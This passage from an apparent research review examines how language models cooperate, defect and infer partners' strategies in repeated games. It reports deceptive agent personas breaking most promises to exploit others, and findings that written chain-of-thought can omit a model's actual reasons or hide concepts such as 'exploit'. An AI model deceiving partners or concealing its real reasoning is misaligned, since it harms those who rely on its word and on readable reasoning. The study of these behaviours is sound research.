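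Some language models may also retaliate more like grim trigger than tit-for-tat. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) as finding that GPT-4 defected in every later round once the other player had defected. An exploratory defection against such a model would end cooperation for good.

### A probe in round 6

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) describes an exploratory defection in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of Gemma-3-12B, Google's small open model from 2025. The payoffs and the stated δ of 0.7 were the same as in the worked example, but the games lasted 30 rounds, which the players did not know. The software reversed each chosen move with a probability of 10 per cent, and the prompt warned that either player might sometimes take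 an unintended action.

In the published example of a game without messages, both agents cooperated for the first few rounds. In round 6, one defected to "probe the opponent's strategy", calling this a "calculated risk". One agent then returned to cooperation while the other retaliated. By round 20, each had decided that the other "is unlikely to return to a cooperative strategy", and both defected until the end.

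This follows the theoretical pattern closely, but it is one game, and random reversals could have caused much the same collapse. In any ten rounds, there is about an 88 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 moves will be reversed, so an accidental defection would probably have started retaliation before long even without the probe.

The accidents also make a deliberate test less useful. An agent that waited would often get similar information by seeing how its partner responds when chance turns the agent's cooperation into defection. That response is harder to interpret, though, because the partner's next move may be reversed too and the partner may excuse the defection as an accident.

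Tirapongprasert and colleagues also compared the agents' intended moves with the strategies in the Axelrod library. Without messages, agents with no special instructions resembled unforgiving variants of tit-for-tat. One of the closest matches was Two Tits for Tat, which answers a defection with two of its own. Without random reversals, the test from the worked example would lose 1.57 points against that rule, compared with 0.10 against ordinary tit-for-tat. So the agent that called its probe a calculated risk was probably facing a partner too unforgiving for testing to be worthwhile.

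Once both players are defecting, testing a partner by cooperating makes more sense. An agent that cooperates for one round after mutual defection gives up 1 point. If its partner plays ordinary tit-for-tat, cooperation resumes in the next round, and the agent can expect 7 points from the test onward, instead of 3.33 from continued defection. If the only other possibility is a partner that will never cooperate again, then at δ = 0.7 the test is worthwhile when the chance of facing tit-for-tat is above about 21 per cent. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* reports a test like this by an OpenAI model. After defecting repeatedly, the model wrote that it "may be worth testing" whether its opponent would cooperate again, and then cooperated. Its opponent was a script that chose at random, so the test could not restore cooperation.

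### Asking instead of testing

Tirapongprasert and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether messages help. They ran 15 games for each pairing of three personas, with and without messages. Neutral agents had no special instructions, benevolent agents had to care equally about both players' payoffs, and deceptive agents could mislead their partners for their own benefit. In the games with messages, each agent could send one short, non-binding sentence a round.

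The probability that a neutral agent returned to cooperation after mutual defection was 0.09 without messages (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.14) and 0.22 with them (0.18 to 0.27). In the published example, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it was defecting this round but hoped they could "both cooperate moving forward". Both cooperated in round 18 and mostly continued to do so until the end.

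An agent can use a message to explain that a defection was a test or an accident rather than the start of a lasting attack, which a move alone cannot convey. It can also ask what its partner intends. But messages increased cooperation only modestly, and neutral agents still defected almost four times out of five.

Messages are also useful only if they are mostly true. Neutral agents broke 1.1 per cent of their promises to cooperate and benevolent agents none, while deceptive agents broke 84 per cent. Shi and colleagues found that the same frontier model might keep its announcements in one game and break nearly all of them in another. A player that can't tell whether its partner will keep its word may go back to testing it.

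In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can at least respond to a liar by defecting. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also ran a four-player game in which each agent either harvested apples for itself or cleaned up pollution so apples would keep growing for everyone. When one deceptive agent played with three benevolent ones, messages raised its average payoff from 3.76 to 7.13 a round and lowered the others' average from 2.14 to 1.38 each. The deceptive agent often promised to clean and then harvested. The others kept cleaning, and they could not help one another this way without also helping the liar.

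None of this shows that more reasoning leads to more testing. The researchers told the agents to "think step by step" before every choice in every condition, so the depth of reasoning never varied. They also didn't count how often agents defected to test a partner.

### How often do models test their partners?

It is plausible that more reasoning causes models to defect more often to test their partners, but no published study appears to have counted such defections at different reasoning depths.

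Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues came closest to counting exploratory defections when they classified the reasons models gave for their decisions in a public goods game. One category, "learning and experimentation", covered decisions made to gather information or try a new strategy. It appeared in 2.3 per cent of contribution decisions by the non-reasoning models and 0.9 per cent of those by the reasoning model o1-mini, though the 95 per cent intervals overlapped. For the choice between institutions, the figures were 3.7 and 0.5 per cent. If anything, the reasoning model gave such reasons less often. But the category includes experiments with both higher and lower contributions, so it doesn't measure exploratory defection.

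Yadav and colleagues had no category for testing a partner when they searched their agents' private thoughts, so their classification would miss such tests. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) studied models that traded as customers and suppliers, and classed 93.6 per cent of customers' defections as deliberate. But a deliberate defection isn't necessarily a test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which defected unilaterally in 90 per cent of its games as a customer, typically withheld the final payment after receiving all the goods, when there was little left to learn that it could use.

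Moves alone can at least set an upper limit on how often models defect to test their partners. An exploratory defection, as in the worked example, interrupts mutual cooperation or comes in the opening round. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 tended not to defect first. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 99.2 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation when the match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, and 98.1 per cent when the chance was 25 per cent. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 99.2 and 99.5 per cent. These two models therefore defected at most 2 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, and only some of those defections can have been tests.

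Even rare tests can do harm in a long game. If each of two players has a 1 per cent chance of defecting in any round, there is about a 44 per cent chance that at least one of them will defect in the last 29 rounds of a 30-round game. Whether cooperation survives then depends on how the players respond.

These rates leave out opening moves. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* describes the Gemini models as "more willing to experiment with defection" and notes that this served them badly against grim trigger. In the matches with a 10 per cent chance of ending, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in only 70 per cent of its moves against that script. Since it so rarely broke off mutual cooperation, it probably defected in the first round of many of those matches. But a model can also open with defection because it considered only that round's payoff, and the move alone doesn't show whether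 it was a test.

A model's stated reason doesn't establish that it defected to test its partner, because a model that was going to defect anyway can also call its move a probe. Its later moves are better evidence, since a model that was testing should act differently if its partner retaliates than if its partner lets the defection pass. An experimenter could pair a model with scripts that cooperate until it defects, after which some retaliate and others keep cooperating. The experimenter could then vary only the model's reasoning depth and count the first defections after which the model adjusts to its partner's response.

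## Does longer reasoning give a model a stable view of its partner?

A player can learn from its partner's response to defection only if it interprets that response correctly. Partner inference means judging from past moves what rule a partner follows. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, November 2026) follows a small model's view of its partner through its chain of thought, sentence by sentence. Reasoning greatly improved the model's play against four scripted opponents. But against tit-for-tat, reasoning left the model about as likely to misjudge its partner and made it much more likely to defect.

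### A readout after every sentence

The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, is an open reasoning model from early 2025 with 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. It played 50 games with Axelrod's payoffs against each of five scripted opponents. One script always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, and the other two played tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The model was told there was a 70 per cent chance of another round, but every game lasted 30 rounds. Before each choice, it saw up to ten past rounds. It was told that its partner was a "fixed opponent", but not what rules the partner might follow.

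To see how the model's view developed, Tirapongprasert and colleagues split each chain of thought into sentences. They gave the model its own reasoning up to a certain sentence, ended the reasoning there and asked two multiple-choice questions: which of five rules does the partner follow, and will you cooperate or defect? They did this after every sentence and once before any reasoning, each time recording the probability the model gave to each option's letter. Each round therefore produced one curve for the model's belief about its partner and another for its intended action.

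The readout forces the model to divide its probability among five rules, with no option for "don't know", and the question supplies a list of rules that the model did not have while playing. A sudden swing in the probabilities may mean that the model's view of its partner changed, or only that it had no settled view and its answer shifted between letters.

In a second test, the researchers looked for sentences that later reasoning depends on. They deleted one sentence, kept the rest and measured how much the model's next-word predictions changed in each later sentence. Neighbouring sentences affect each other more than distant ones, so the researchers compared each effect with the average for sentences equally far apart. They counted a later sentence as dependent on the deleted one if the effect was at least eight times that average. In one game against the unconditional cooperator, deleting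 the sentence in which the model noticed its partner's steady cooperation changed its predictions in the later sentences where it settled on that rule.

In most of the chains of thought, the model reviewed the record, formed and checked a guess about its partner, and then calculated payoffs.

### Better play against everyone except tit-for-tat

The table compares the readouts before any reasoning with those after the complete chain of thought. Defecting is the best action against the first three partners, and cooperating is best against tit-for-tat. Against grim trigger, it is best to cooperate until the first defection and defect afterward.

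| Partner | Right rule, before | Right rule, after | Probability of best action, before | Probability of best action, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.7% | 87.8% | 0.271 | 0.833 |
| Always defects | 90.6% | 96.0% | 0.342 | 0.936 |
| Random | 0% | 26.1% | 0.320 | 0.868 |
| Grim trigger | 9.7% | 20.7% | 0.407 | 0.879 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49.3% | 51.4% | 0.713 | 0.352 |

Much of the change is the same in every row, although the figures look like four successes and one failure. Before reasoning, the model's probability of defecting was between 27 and 34 per cent against the first three partners and 29 per cent against tit-for-tat. After reasoning, these figures rose to between 83 and 94 per cent and to 65 per cent, respectively. Reasoning helped the model tell its partners apart, since it then defected less against tit-for-tat than against the others. But it also made the model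 more willing to defect against all of them, which counts as better play against any partner that won't reciprocate.

The clearest case is the random partner, which the model recognised only about a quarter of the time after reasoning, even though it gave the best action a probability of 0.868. A player that defects without knowing whom it faces will do well against a random partner but badly against tit-for-tat.

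The model's score of 49.3 per cent against tit-for-tat before reasoning may also have owed little to the evidence. At that stage it almost never named the unconditional cooperator or the random player, so it may simply have had a habit of answering "tit-for-tat". The readout before reasoning also requires a reasoning model to answer without the text it was trained to rely on, and a model trained to answer directly might behave differently.

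How many points a defection loses depends on when it happens. At δ = 0.7, one defection during mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat loses only 0.10 of a point if the player then returns to cooperation. Once both players are defecting, waiting one more round before cooperating again loses 1.1 points. The model increasingly made this larger mistake. Its probability of defecting against tit-for-tat rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten, by which time the record contained more mutual defection.

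### Talking itself out of the right answer

In 94.6 per cent of the rounds against tit-for-tat that ended with the wrong view of the partner, the model had held the right view earlier in its chain of thought. These were roughly 690 of the 1,500 rounds.

Round 10 of one game shows how this can happen even though the model could see all nine earlier rounds. In the first part of its reasoning, the probability it gave to tit-for-tat rose close to 1 and fell back towards 0 twice, while its probability of defecting stayed near one half. Around sentence 50, the probability of tit-for-tat returned to 1 and remained there until sentence 67, which begins "But in Round 3, I Defected again". After going back to this old defection, the model had rejected tit-for-tat, the right answer, by sentence 75. The probability of tit-for-tat fell to almost nothing, the probability of defecting began to rise, and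 the model did not reconsider before it chose.

The record in that round was good evidence that the partner was playing tit-for-tat. The partner had opened with cooperation, which rules out a strategy of always defecting, and had answered the model's defections with its own, which rules out always cooperating. A random partner would make the same nine moves only once in 512 games. The only other serious alternative was grim trigger, which would fit the record only if the model had never gone back to cooperating after its first defection.

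Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute such reversals to how the model uses its reasoning. Against the two partners that are easy to recognise, it used about 31 per cent of its sentences to identify the partner's rule. Against the other three, it used half that share, while reciting the record and backtracking took up about 46 per cent of its sentences by the middle of the game and 50 per cent late in the game. Each time the model goes back over the record, it may find the right rule, but it may also misread a move.

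The timing fits this description. The model's belief about its partner typically reached its final value 29 per cent of the way through the chain of thought against the unconditional defector, but only at 88 per cent against tit-for-tat. Its intended action typically settled at 98 per cent, whichever partner it faced. So against tit-for-tat, the model usually chose its action soon after its belief last changed.

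Even with the figure of 94.6 per cent, the evidence doesn't establish that longer reasoning tends to replace right views with wrong ones, though it does support calling the model's view unstable. With a readout after each of 70 or more sentences and a belief that swings this widely, almost any chain of thought would reach the right answer at some point. The study doesn't report how many of the rounds that ended with the right view had held a wrong one earlier. Since the model recognised tit-for-tat about as often after reasoning as before, its changes of mind seem to have gone in both directions and roughly cancelled out.

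Over the whole game, instability within rounds turned into more lasting errors about the partner. When the partner was playing tit-for-tat, the average probability the model gave to that strategy fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.48 in the next ten and 0.43 in the last ten. The model also expressed confusion less often as the game went on, whether or not its view was correct. Each prompt contained only past moves, not the model's earlier reasoning, so a wrong view could carry over to the next round only through the moves it caused. When the model defected, tit-for-tat copied the defection, which made the record of moves look more like that of a partner that always defects.

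Some of these later mistakes come from a lack of evidence rather than errors of reasoning. If both players have defected throughout a ten-round window, a model that sees only that window cannot tell whether its partner is playing tit-for-tat, grim trigger or permanent defection, because all three would produce the same record.

### How sure does a player need to be?

A player that can't identify its partner can cooperate despite more doubt when the game is longer. If the partner either plays grim trigger or always defects, cooperating scores at least as well on average as defecting when the chance of grim trigger is at least (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1), the threshold already worked out for Axelrod's payoffs. That is about 27 per cent at δ = 0.7 and about 0.5 per cent at δ = 0.99. The threshold falls because the potential gain from cooperating grows from 2.67 points to 196, while the potential loss stays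 at 1 point. The threshold is the same if the reciprocating partner plays tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat also keeps defecting against a player that always defects.

Doubt about the partner therefore justifies defection only in short games. A player that is 80 per cent sure that its partner will always defect is right to defect at δ = 0.7, when the average game lasts a little over three rounds. At δ = 0.99, it would need to be more than 99.5 per cent sure.

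By this standard, the small DeepSeek model's trouble with tit-for-tat looks like too much certainty. Its average belief that its partner was playing tit-for-tat was at least 0.43 in every third of the game, and a player that held that belief in every round would have cooperated. But the average combines two groups of games. In some, the model ended its reasoning nearly sure of tit-for-tat and usually cooperated, and in others it was nearly sure of something else and usually defected.

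The same applies after ten rounds of mutual defection, when three rules fit the record equally well. A player that gave each rule a probability of one third would still have reason to try cooperating once, because at δ = 0.7 this is worthwhile if the chance of tit-for-tat is above about 21 per cent. A player that settles on permanent defection because it fits the record has ignored the other two rules.

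### When the right view ends cooperation

Recognising the partner does not guarantee cooperation either. In a published game against the unconditional cooperator, the model cooperated for seven rounds and defected from round 8 onward. It earned 136 points instead of the 90 it would have earned by cooperating throughout. Its partner earned 21 instead of 90, and their combined total was 157 instead of 180. This is a success by the usual standard of self-interested play, and the table above lists it as one.

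In that game, the record before round 8 contained only mutual cooperation, which fits tit-for-tat and grim trigger as well as it fits unconditional cooperation. The model gambled and happened to gain. At δ = 0.7, permanent defection gains 6.67 points against an unconditional cooperator and loses 2.67 against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, so it beats steady cooperation only if the chance of an unconditional cooperator is above about 29 per cent. At δ = 0.99, the threshold is 49 per cent. Defecting once to see how the partner responded would have risked fewer points.

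In a round from another game, the model had better grounds for its view of its partner. It concluded in its chain of thought that the partner had cooperated "regardless of my choice", and five sentences later it decided to defect. Better inference about the partner would not have preserved cooperation here, because the inference was already correct and the model was pursuing its own payoff.

Research with simple algorithmic agents, which are not language models, supports the same conclusion. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) let agents learn their partner's tendencies during play and separately varied how much weight the agents gave the partner's interests. Learning about the partner raised cooperation only modestly. Agents that gave the partner's interests enough weight cooperated almost all the time, whether or not they could learn.

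Larger commercial models also cooperated less often when they modelled their partner. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros collected a short written rationale for every move in their prisoner's dilemma tournaments. They had two language models label about 3,200 of these rationales by whether they offered a view of the opponent. In all the tournaments except the one with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, Google's Gemini models cooperated in 82 per cent of the moves whose rationale modelled the opponent and 96 per cent of the others. For OpenAI's models, the figures were 89 and 100 per cent.

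The comparison is lopsided because only 48 of the Gemini rationales and 95 of the OpenAI ones did not model the opponent. Some of those probably came from first moves, when there is no record to interpret. Also, one labelling model counted only explicit guesses about the opponent's type, while the other counted any reaction to the opponent's past moves. Their agreement beyond chance was only moderate, at 0.60 where 1 is perfect.

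Less cooperation is not always worse play. After an opponent defected, OpenAI's models retaliated in 76.2 per cent of the cases where they modelled the opponent and in none of the cases where they did not. For Gemini, the figures were 96.6 and 84.9 per cent. The lower cooperation rates may therefore partly reflect models tracking defections and retaliating, as tit-for-tat would.

### Do the written words produce the choice?

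All of this evidence relies on written reasoning as a guide to why a model acts. Payne and Alloui-Cros go further and argue that "the rationale *is* the decision-making process made visible". The model writes the rationale first, and the move follows from it as part of the same text. They also cite an OpenAI model that wrote that both players had cooperated in every round, when its opponent had just defected, and then cooperated. They reason that the model would more likely have retaliated if the rationale were only an excuse for a decision already made from the real record. But the model may have misread the record before it wrote anything, in which case the misreading caused both the sentence and the move.

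*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes tests outside game theory in which researchers slipped a suggested answer into a question. Models usually adopted the suggestion and wrote an argument for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs were used to train the small model in the prisoner's dilemma study, did so about 39 per cent of the time. A model's stated reason for defecting could likewise omit the actual cause.

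The answer may depend on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On easy recall questions, they could detect the final answer in the models' internal activity long before the text revealed it, so much of the remaining reasoning was for show. On difficult multi-step questions, the reasoning looked genuine. Backtracking occurred almost only in responses where the models' internal beliefs also shifted substantially. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) likewise cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

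Inferring what a partner is like from a long record is probably one of the harder tasks. In the prisoner's dilemma study, the readout of the intended action typically kept changing until the last few sentences, which would be odd if the model had decided at the start. Against all five partners, changes in belief also came before changes in action more often than after them. Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that beliefs guide the decision, though they don't claim that beliefs are its only cause. However, their readout relies on the model's answer to a question, and Boppana and colleagues found that internal activity can reveal an answer before the model's words do, so the model may have decided earlier than the readout shows.

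The sentence-removal test provides only partial support. It deletes a sentence but keeps the rest of the text as the model first wrote it, so it measures how much the deletion changes the model's predictions about that text, not what the model would have written or chosen instead. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that one chain of thought is not enough for causal claims, because a model can restore a deleted idea a few sentences later. It has models continue many times from the same point and compares the outcomes. Nobody seems to have done this for a repeated dilemma. Deleting "But in Round 3, I Defected again" and letting the model continue a hundred times would show whether that sentence made the model miss the right answer.

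The prisoner's dilemma study also found signs of ideas that the model wrote down only later or not at all. It used a technique that translates activity in the model's inner layers into words the model is disposed to produce. In round 17 of a game against tit-for-tat, the technique detected words such as "exploit" 605 tokens before the text first mentioned exploitation. The model had briefly considered tit-for-tat, then the possibility that its partner was punishing or exploiting it, and finally defected. Across all games, the technique often detected words such as "sucker" and "vulnerable", and in 96.9 per cent of the rounds where it did, none of them appeared in the model's chain of thought.

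An unspoken fear of exploitation may explain why the model defects, but this evidence does not establish it. The technique lists 20 candidate words at every position in a long text, so an idea can appear in the lists without having any influence, and the model may have expressed the same worry in other words. The researchers suggest suppressing these ideas to see whether the model then cooperates more, but they have not yet done so.

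### Partners that are also forming a view

A scripted partner follows the same rule however suspicious the model becomes, but a partner that also reasons can change its behaviour. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) demonstrates the difference with algorithmic agents in a prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, where moves are sometimes reversed at random. The agents try to infer whether a defection was intended. Inferring intent helped against tit-for-tat at every error rate except the highest, 25 per cent. When two such agents played each other, it helped at an error rate of 5 per cent, but their rate of mutual cooperation collapsed to 0.25 as the error rate rose from 10 to 15 per cent.

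The agents can become trapped because doubt changes their behaviour. If moves go wrong 10 per cent of the time, an agent that sees a single defection should treat it as an accident only if it was already more than 90 per cent sure that its partner meant to cooperate. A less confident agent retaliates, and its partner then has a deliberate defection to interpret. Looking further ahead can make this worse, because an agent that gives its partner a 95 per cent chance of staying cooperative in each round will give it less than a 50 per cent chance of staying cooperative for 14 rounds in a row.

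The small DeepSeek model could not form a stable view even of a scripted opponent, so its results may understate the problem in self-play. Or they may overstate it, because larger models might interpret the history of play better. The best recent evidence on whether they do comes from a different kind of game. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had models play repeated hide-and-seek, in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. The opponents were algorithms that form explicit beliefs about the model, so the researchers could check the model's view of its opponent against the truth.

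OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was poor at estimating what its opponent expected it to do. Its average squared error was 0.027, about twice what it would have been had the model always answered 50 per cent. When Xie and colleagues told GPT-5.4 the opponent's true belief, it picked the best action in 96.3 per cent of 54 decisions, up from 66.7 per cent. It could use a correct view of its opponent but had trouble forming one. More reasoning effort did not reliably help the models in these games. As the hider against one of the more sophisticated opponents, GPT-OSS-20B made the winning choice 48.4 per cent of the time at low effort, 47.0 at medium and 47.7 at high, slightly worse than flipping a coin.

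Hide-and-seek is purely competitive, so these results concern the ability to read an opponent, not the willingness to cooperate. Two other experiments test pure coordination, where both players want the same outcome and the only difficulty is arriving at it together.

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) varied how deeply players reason about each other in such a game. Two copies of Llama-3.3-70B chose between two options for 15 rounds and each earned 5 points whenever their choices differed. A level-0 player responded to the last round without predicting its partner. A level-1 player predicted what a level-0 partner would do, and a level-2 player predicted a level-1 partner. The players began every game with the same choice.

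When the players could see only the previous round, partners one level apart earned all 75 possible points and every other pairing earned none. Two players at the same level always had the wrong view of each other. Two level-1 players, for example, each expected the other to switch, so both stayed where they were and clashed again in every round. The score depended on whether each player's view of the other was right, and more reasoning about the partner didn't help or hurt in itself.

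Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's level during play. It earned at least 70 points with every fixed-level partner. But two of these agents earned nothing together when each always acted on its best current estimate, because both revised their estimates in step. When they chose among their estimates with some randomness, they earned 68 points.

This problem does not apply directly to a repeated dilemma. Mu's players had to act differently from each other, which is hard for two players that think alike, but two such players can both cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The failure also shrank when the researchers offered a third option and made the model's choices more random; two level-1 players then earned 54 points. Even so, in a repeated dilemma a player can still reason correctly from a mistaken view of its partner, and a partner doing the same may never correct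 it.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, studied the opposite task, in which players who can't communicate must choose the same option. People manage this by picking whatever stands out. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high reasoning levels on 28 questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. More reasoning didn't reliably improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then defaulted to the first option listed, which didn't help it coordinate because the researchers had shuffled the order.

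Some of the failures came from considering too many associations. One question offered the year 2000 and four years around 1980, and most people guessing a partner's choice picked 2000. When prompted to think like someone from Nottingham, GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning often picked 1978, because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year. That association helps only if the partner thinks of it too.

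Aharon and colleagues also used a bargaining game that mixes shared and opposed interests. Each player assigns every disk on a board to itself or to its partner. If they agree, the chosen player receives the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. This is still not a dilemma, because claiming a disk that the partner also claims only makes both players lose points. When GPT-OSS played against recorded human choices with the plain prompt, the two players' combined average was 53.1 points at low reasoning, 55.1 at medium and 53.6 at high. Using the 120-billion-parameter model instead of the 20-billion one raised the combined average from 47.3 to 60.6.

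## When does reasoning leave cooperation intact or raise it?

In some experiments, models cooperate about as much when they reason at length as when they answer directly, or more. The largest of these is Affonso's study from April 2026, in which 25 models made 826,990 choices in 38 games. It includes three pairs in which one model thinks before it answers and its counterpart does not.

### Three pairs with and without thinking

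Ten of the 38 games measure cooperation. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three are public goods games, and the others involve a shared resource, a shared restaurant bill and a crowded bar. Most lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. The six models in the three pairs played each other, ten other models, copies of themselves and scripted opponents. The table gives each model's cooperation rate (in per cent) and how often it cooperated after its partner had cooperated or defected in the previous round. In each pair, the model without thinking comes first.

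| Pair | Cooperation rate | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off and on | 39.8, 39.3 | 68.5, 67.9 | 5.1, 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off and on | 28.5, 26.5 | 54.0, 50.1 | 11.1, 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 31.0, 36.6 | 54.8, 50.7 | 8.8, 22.8 |

Thinking barely changed the cooperation rates of Haiku and Gemini. If each game counts as an independent trial, the 95 per cent intervals for the change are about −5 to +4 percentage points for Haiku and −5 to +1 for Gemini. Thinking may have had a small effect on either model, but these intervals exclude a collapse like the one Li and Shirado found when they turned on thinking in Qwen3-30B. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated 5.6 points more than V3, with an interval from 1 to 10 points.

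In all three pairs, the thinking models scored higher for strategic depth, which Affonso measured with games such as a guessing contest. In that contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins, so a good player has to predict what the others will predict. Thinking therefore made the models better at reasoning about other players without making them much less cooperative.

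R1's higher cooperation rate comes entirely from how it responds to defection. It cooperated more than twice as often as V3 after its partner defected, but slightly less often than V3 after its partner cooperated. A player that behaves this way is better at restoring cooperation but also easier to exploit.

In every pair, the thinking model was somewhat less likely to return its partner's cooperation. A simple calculation shows how this could affect mutual cooperation. Suppose two copies of a model play for a long time, and each cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and q after its partner defects. The long-run cooperation rate x must then satisfy

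x = px + q(1 − x), so x = q/(1 − p + q).

Based on the figures in the table, thinking lowers x from 14 to 10 per cent for Haiku and from 19 to 12 per cent for Gemini. For DeepSeek, x is 16 per cent with V3 and 32 per cent with R1. These estimates are rough because the probabilities combine different games and partners, but they show how much forgiveness matters. If both copies occasionally defect and rarely forgive, they soon end up defecting together, however cooperative they were at first.

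One weakness of the comparison is that turning thinking off didn't stop the models from writing. Affonso collected 545,691 visible explanations of at least 30 characters, about two for every three choices. If the models wrote these before choosing, the pairs compare more reasoning with less, rather than reasoning with none.

The other weakness is that a lower cooperation rate isn't always worse for the players. In the harshest of the four prisoner's dilemmas, a player who defects alone gets 7 points, while mutual cooperation gives each player 3. Two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points each per round, more than they would get by always cooperating. They would have the highest possible joint score with a cooperation rate of 50 per cent.

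### Differences between developers, and the last round

The effects of thinking in these pairs are small compared with the differences between models. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent for OpenAI's eight models, from 8.3 to 56.8 for Google's six and from 39.3 to 71.5 for Anthropic's six. The single models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba cooperated 19.9, 37.5 and 49.4 per cent of the time.

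Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation. Grouping the models by developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance between their published cooperation rates, but random groups of the same sizes would account for 25 per cent on average.

Anthropic's lead is also partly due to the partners its models played. Its four larger models played only against scripts, while Haiku also played against other language models, many of which defected. Claude Opus 4.6's partners cooperated in 72 per cent of rounds and Haiku's in 50 per cent. If Haiku's partners had cooperated as often as Opus's, Haiku's own rate would have been about 14 percentage points higher. But the partners' rates partly reflect the models' own behaviour, since scripts like tit-for-tat return cooperation.

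Developers also differ in how their models play a last round that everyone knows is coming. The table shows cooperation rates in per cent.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0 |

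Some of the partners were scripts that always defect, so even a model that reciprocates could not keep its cooperation rate near 100 per cent. The sharp falls in round 10 are therefore more informative than the levels. Google's models and GPT-4.1 defected when their partner could no longer retaliate. They did not extend this reasoning back to the first round, as backward induction requires, so it reduced cooperation only in the last round.

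GPT-4.1 has no thinking mode, yet it defected in the last round almost as reliably as the Gemini models. R1 reasons at length, but it cooperated at roughly the same rate in all ten rounds. Long reasoning is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to play the last round differently.

In their explanations, Claude Opus 4.6 also used the word "fairness" more often than GPT-5 Nano did, at 4.7 times per 1,000 words compared with 0.2. GPT-5 Nano, which hardly ever cooperated, used "equilibrium" three times as often as Opus did. What a model treats as relevant may affect cooperation more than how long it reasons, but these counts can't establish that the vocabulary influenced the choices.

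### Generous and extortionate partners

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, from October 2026, gives more encouraging evidence about reasoning models. It tests three older models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) and three newer reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2).

The researchers presented the 20-round prisoner's dilemma as an investment game and told the models that their partner was a participant from an online pool. Each player got 5 points for mutual cooperation and 3 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 7 and the cooperator 2. Before the game, the prompt described the partner as cooperative, competitive or unknown, and after every round the model received a picture of the partner's facial expression.

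The partner was really a script, either a generous one that always rewarded cooperation or an extortionate one that never let the other player come out ahead.

The newer models cooperated with generous partners 91.2 per cent of the time and with extortionate ones 17.7 per cent. The older group, whose average includes human players from an earlier experiment, cooperated with generous partners 74.4 per cent of the time. The printed figure for the older group with extortionate partners is 33.4 per cent, the same as for partners with a bad reputation. It is too high to fit the overall averages, which imply a rate between 18 and 32 per cent.

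Claude's average cooperation rate barely changed between the older and newer versions, from 56.8 to 56.7 per cent, while OpenAI's rose from 42.9 to 54.4 per cent. The newer models mainly became better at cooperating with partners that rewarded it.

Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 sometimes gave long-term reasons for cooperating. In the first round of one game, Gemini 3 exploited a partner with a bad reputation, and it expected retaliation in the second. It cooperated anyway, arguing that with 19 rounds left it was worth risking a lower payoff to reach 5 points a round. In a similar game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that cooperating with a defector would bring it 2 points instead of 3, a small loss for one round. Both compared a single round's loss with gains in later rounds, a step missing from Qwen3's one-round calculations.

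The models probably handled extortionate partners less successfully. Their moves usually fit tit-for-tat best, or permanent defection if the partner had a bad reputation. If these scripted partners resemble the extortionate ones in Jung and colleagues' experiment, steady cooperation would have earned more than steady defection, and the newer models would have lost points by refusing to be exploited.

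With a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in the last round of all 90 games and GPT-5.2 in none. Gemini 3 cooperated in 55, including 26 of the 30 where the partner had a good reputation and 9 of the 30 where the partner had a bad one. GPT-5.2 earned 2 extra points by defecting at the end of a game in which it had mostly cooperated.

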